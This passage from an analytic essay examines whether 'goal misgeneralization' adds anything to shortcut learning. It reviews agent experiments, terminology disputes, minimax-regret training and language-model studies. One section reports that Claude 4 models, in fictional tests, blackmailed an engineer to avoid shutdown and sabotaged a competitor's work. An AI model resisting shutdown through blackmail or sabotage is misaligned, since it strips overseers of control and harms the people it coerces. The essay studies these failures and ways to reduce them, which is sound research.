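Under this definition, the model does not need to represent a goal internally or want anything. The definition is also stricter than Langosco's in one respect, because it excludes agents that could not have done the intended task.

A toy example shows how correct data can support the wrong goal. An assistant learns weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night by watching a customer, Alice, choose flights. Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three. She picks a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a night flight with one stop costing 4. Under her weights, the first flight scores −7 − 3 = −10 and the second −4 − 5 − 3 = −12. But the weights (1, −5, 2) predict the same choice, with scores of 7 + 2 = 9 and 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. They also fit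 her other recorded choices, although they describe someone who likes expensive flights at night. If the assistant learns these weights and later chooses between a non-stop day flight costing 3 and a non-stop night flight costing 9, it will book the night flight.

In the most striking example with a trained agent, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world in an order it didn't know. During training, another bot often showed it the correct order. When Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the mistake. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability.

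In another game, an agent earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained it on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on runs of 200. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long runs. A third agent earned rewards for chopping trees and never stopped learning. As it got better at chopping, it caused a distribution shift by destroying nearly all the trees, and it took a long time to learn to leave enough standing for the forest to grow back.

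They also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out an expression such as j + o − 6. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the goal of asking only for missing values and the goal of always asking something before answering.

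Shah and colleagues were less sure that InstructGPT showed goal misgeneralization when it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training questions were mostly harmless, it might have learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first during training. If they rewarded answers like this one, the feedback was wrong and the model had learned what it was taught. Whether this is goal misgeneralization therefore depends on how the raters would have judged a refusal, which nobody recorded.

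### How new is the distinction?

Goal misgeneralization is arguably a new idea because earlier researchers mostly measured how much performance fell and paid less attention to what the model was doing instead. Following the wrong guide is worse than standing still, but a test that only records whether the agent succeeded would count both as failures. Langosco and colleagues wrote that no earlier academic work had focused on this kind of failure. They named Hubinger's group and Vladimir Mikulik, one of its members, as perhaps the first to make the distinction explicitly, in 2019. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues described the threat as a failure "targeted at achieving a goal" rather than a random one.

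But Langosco and colleagues themselves classify goal misgeneralization as a failure of out-of-distribution generalization, and say it can resemble the use of unreliable features in supervised learning. Geirhos and colleagues had already written that a model using a shortcut does generalize, but in an unintended direction. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of this by Kareem Amin and Singh. The team that built the agent that followed bad guides had already noticed this tendency and suggested training the agent with a wider range of partners.

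Shah and colleagues further weakened the case for novelty by including image classifiers. Their appendix lists the pneumonia network, with "detect hospital" as its misgeneralized goal, and a classifier that detected snow when it was supposed to recognize wolves. Neither example adds anything to shortcut learning. The pneumonia network also fits their criteria poorly, because they require near-perfect performance at some other task after the shift, and in Indiana the network was still detecting pneumonia, though less well.

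Goal misgeneralization is one possible result of causal confusion, in which a model mistakes something that accompanies the cause of a reward for the cause itself. Causal confusion explains the CoinRun agent's mistake well, but it doesn't explain why the agent can still finish the level, because a causally confused model can also lose its skills. For example, the imitation-trained car that brakes only when its brake light is on has no useful skill left in that situation. The argument that goal misgeneralization follows directly from causal confusion is therefore incomplete.

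The boundary between skills and goals is not always clear. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the division a "sensible abstraction" of behaviour, but its own approach does not rely on it. It studies agents that propose their own targets and then judge whether they can reach them. This judgment is a skill, and an agent that does it badly is more likely to pursue a bad target. Improving it can therefore reduce failures of both skill and goal in these agents.

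### The dispute over the word

Some alignment researchers dislike the term for a different reason. In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that it mixes up two problems. An AI might learn a distorted idea of happiness and end up drugging everyone. Or it might never pursue happiness, and instead have a mixture of other drives that happened to make people happy during training. Soares thought "misgeneralization" was misleading for both, especially the second. The concept of genetic fitness never guided humans, for example, so those who use contraception have not misgeneralized it.

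Soares worried that people would dismiss both problems as a lack of intelligence. A smarter AI will understand what people mean by "happiness", but it won't necessarily act on that meaning.

Several readers defended the term. One said the "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, as when someone says that software did the wrong thing. Another replied that the term still suggests there is one natural way to generalize. This reader offered "malgeneralization" instead, but worried that people might take it as short for "malicious generalization". One of the CoinRun researchers said the drugging example was not goal misgeneralization, because an AI rewarded for happiness would still be scoring well. The same researcher said the team's formal definition was flawed in many ways, but knew of none with smaller flaws.

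Another defender argued that the term refers only to the goal that best describes a system's behaviour, and compared the CoinRun agent to a classifier that identifies huskies by the snow. This definition makes the term easier to defend but gives up much of its claim to be new, because "detect snow" would also count as a goal.

Alignment researchers had already used several other names for goal misgeneralization, including "optimization daemons", "inner alignment" and "reward-result gap". When Koch, Langosco and colleagues announced the CoinRun results on the Alignment Forum, they needed a separate post to discuss the community's competing definitions. Casper's complaint about new names for old ideas therefore also applies within the community, which had trouble agreeing on terms for its own concept.

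### Can training prevent it?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out how much variety training needs. Suppose the true goal and the substitute goal call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels, and scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible score, so if α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that has the wrong goal.

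For example, if α is 1% and ε is 2%, such an agent looks good enough. But if 90% of the levels it meets in use are of the revealing kind, and it loses more than 0.5 on each by pursuing the substitute, its average loss is more than 0.45.

The remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most to gain. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

regret(π, θ) = best possible score on θ − score of π on θ

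A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent practises on those. If the agent ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary will keep putting it there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will score within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels the adversary could choose.

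In practice the adversaries were imperfect. With random levels, agents learned the wrong goal in two of three maze games until about 10% of levels were revealing, while 1% was enough in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The best adversary was given the exact best score for each level and worked even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. When it had to estimate those scores in the game with keys and chests, it did worse than random levels. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in rare situations and that designers can create those situations, which is much easier in a maze than in the real world.

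Most of the mathematics here does not depend on goals. The argument about α also applies to photographs of cows, where exceptions are too rare to stop a classifier from relying on the background. The proof about regret does not involve the substitute goal, and it would limit losses from incompetence just as well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization differs from shortcut learning in its emphasis on "shortcut *reward functions*", but in their work this emphasis matters mainly for deciding which levels count as revealing.

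### Testing whether agents have preferences

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides better evidence that goals are a useful concept. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. They then trained most of the agents again with a different object. Finally, they placed each of the 276 possible pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first.

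Nothing in the training required these choices to be consistent. An agent could have chosen crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score. They then calculated the probability of an agent choosing one object over another from their scores, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which RLHF applies to people's preferences. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

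The preferences also depended on an agent's history. Features an agent had learned to seek in the first round kept some of their value after the second, even if they no longer brought a reward. If both objects shared a feature, the agent learned to value the new feature less, so reversing the order of training could change what it ended up seeking. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco's agent had favoured colour, preferring the yellow gem to the red line. We therefore can't assume that agents will favour the same kind of cue in every network and game.

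Consistent choices do not prove that these agents plan or want anything, because a ranking could just reflect how strongly the network responds to each shape and colour. But the ranking does predict how an agent will choose between pairs that were not used to fit it. A list of the cues the agent uses would predict this only if it included how strongly each cue counts.

### Language models and agents

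The concept has spread to arguments about much more capable systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists a badly chosen objective and goal misgeneralization as two general ways that training by reward could produce an AI with harmful aims. It also counts some reward tampering as goal misgeneralization.

This breadth can hide important differences. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups the CoinRun result with emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on something narrow, such as harmful advice, starts to misbehave in many other situations. Both are surprising generalizations, the second because the bad behaviour spreads so far. But emergent misalignment from training on harmful advice is not goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to have received correct feedback.

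Language models offer one new kind of evidence, because researchers can ask them what they are trying to do. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, gave agents a goal in their instructions and had them work on a different one for a while. The longer this phase lasted, the further they drifted from the original goal, and the goals they stated generally matched their behaviour. But these goals came from instructions rather than training, so the study provides little evidence about whether models can report a goal they learned by mistake.

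*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in fictional tests, Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competitor's work. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

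This training did not improve the results of separate automated audits for misbehaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Training the model to advise users facing ethical dilemmas worked about as well on the original test with roughly one twenty-eighth of the data, and it also improved the audit results.

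The narrow training failed much as a shortcut does, because the model learned a rule that worked on the test and on similar cases but did not carry over to others. The original blackmail is a less clear case. Anthropic's researchers think that their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when the model could act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned about AI from books and websites. In support, they found that it misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model misbehaved because its training had not covered this situation, not because it had learned a wrong goal that earned good scores in training. The model kept its skills but not its good behaviour, which is the danger that Langosco and colleagues described, but the cause was different.

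A second Anthropic experiment is closer to the original idea. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they were meant to behave, then trained them all on the same examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. As with Alice's flights, the examples fitted more than one set of values, and the earlier documents helped determine which set a model learned.

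### Which results need the idea of a goal?

| Result | Does shortcut learning explain it? | What the idea of a goal adds |
|---|---|---|
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | Yes, because position always predicted the reward | A reason to check which skills survived |
| A few random coins fix the problem | Yes | Nothing |
| Gopher asks "What's 6?" | Yes, because every example began with a question | Very little |
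| An agent follows a bad guide and scores below random | It explains why the agent follows | It explains why the outcome is worse than random behaviour |
| Agents' choices fit a single ranking | It explains why some features count more | Predictions about pairs left out of the fitting |
| Training on test-like dilemmas doesn't carry over | Yes | Little, unless the model turns out to pursue something consistently |

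Shortcut learning is usually enough to explain why a model learned the wrong thing and how more varied data might help. The idea of a goal is more useful for predicting what a model will do next and how much harm it could cause. It therefore helps most with agents that take many steps, and adds almost nothing for a classifier that gives a single answer.

### The verdict on goal misgeneralization

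Goal misgeneralization adds less to shortcut learning than its name suggests, but it does add a distinction between an agent that loses its abilities and one that keeps them but uses them for something else. Alignment researchers have a good claim to have originated this distinction, since they stated it explicitly by 2019 and built the first experiments designed to show it in trained agents. The broader idea that a model can learn the wrong rule from correct training data was well established before the alignment community took it up, so calling a classifier's reliance on snow "goal misgeneralization" only relabels it.

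Both groups were also fairly open about drawing on earlier work. Langosco and colleagues cite the work on dataset bias, camera traps and shortcuts, and Shah and colleagues cite the X-ray study. Neither paper established how common the problem is outside experiments built to produce it. Shah and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that they had designed many of their examples to show the failure.
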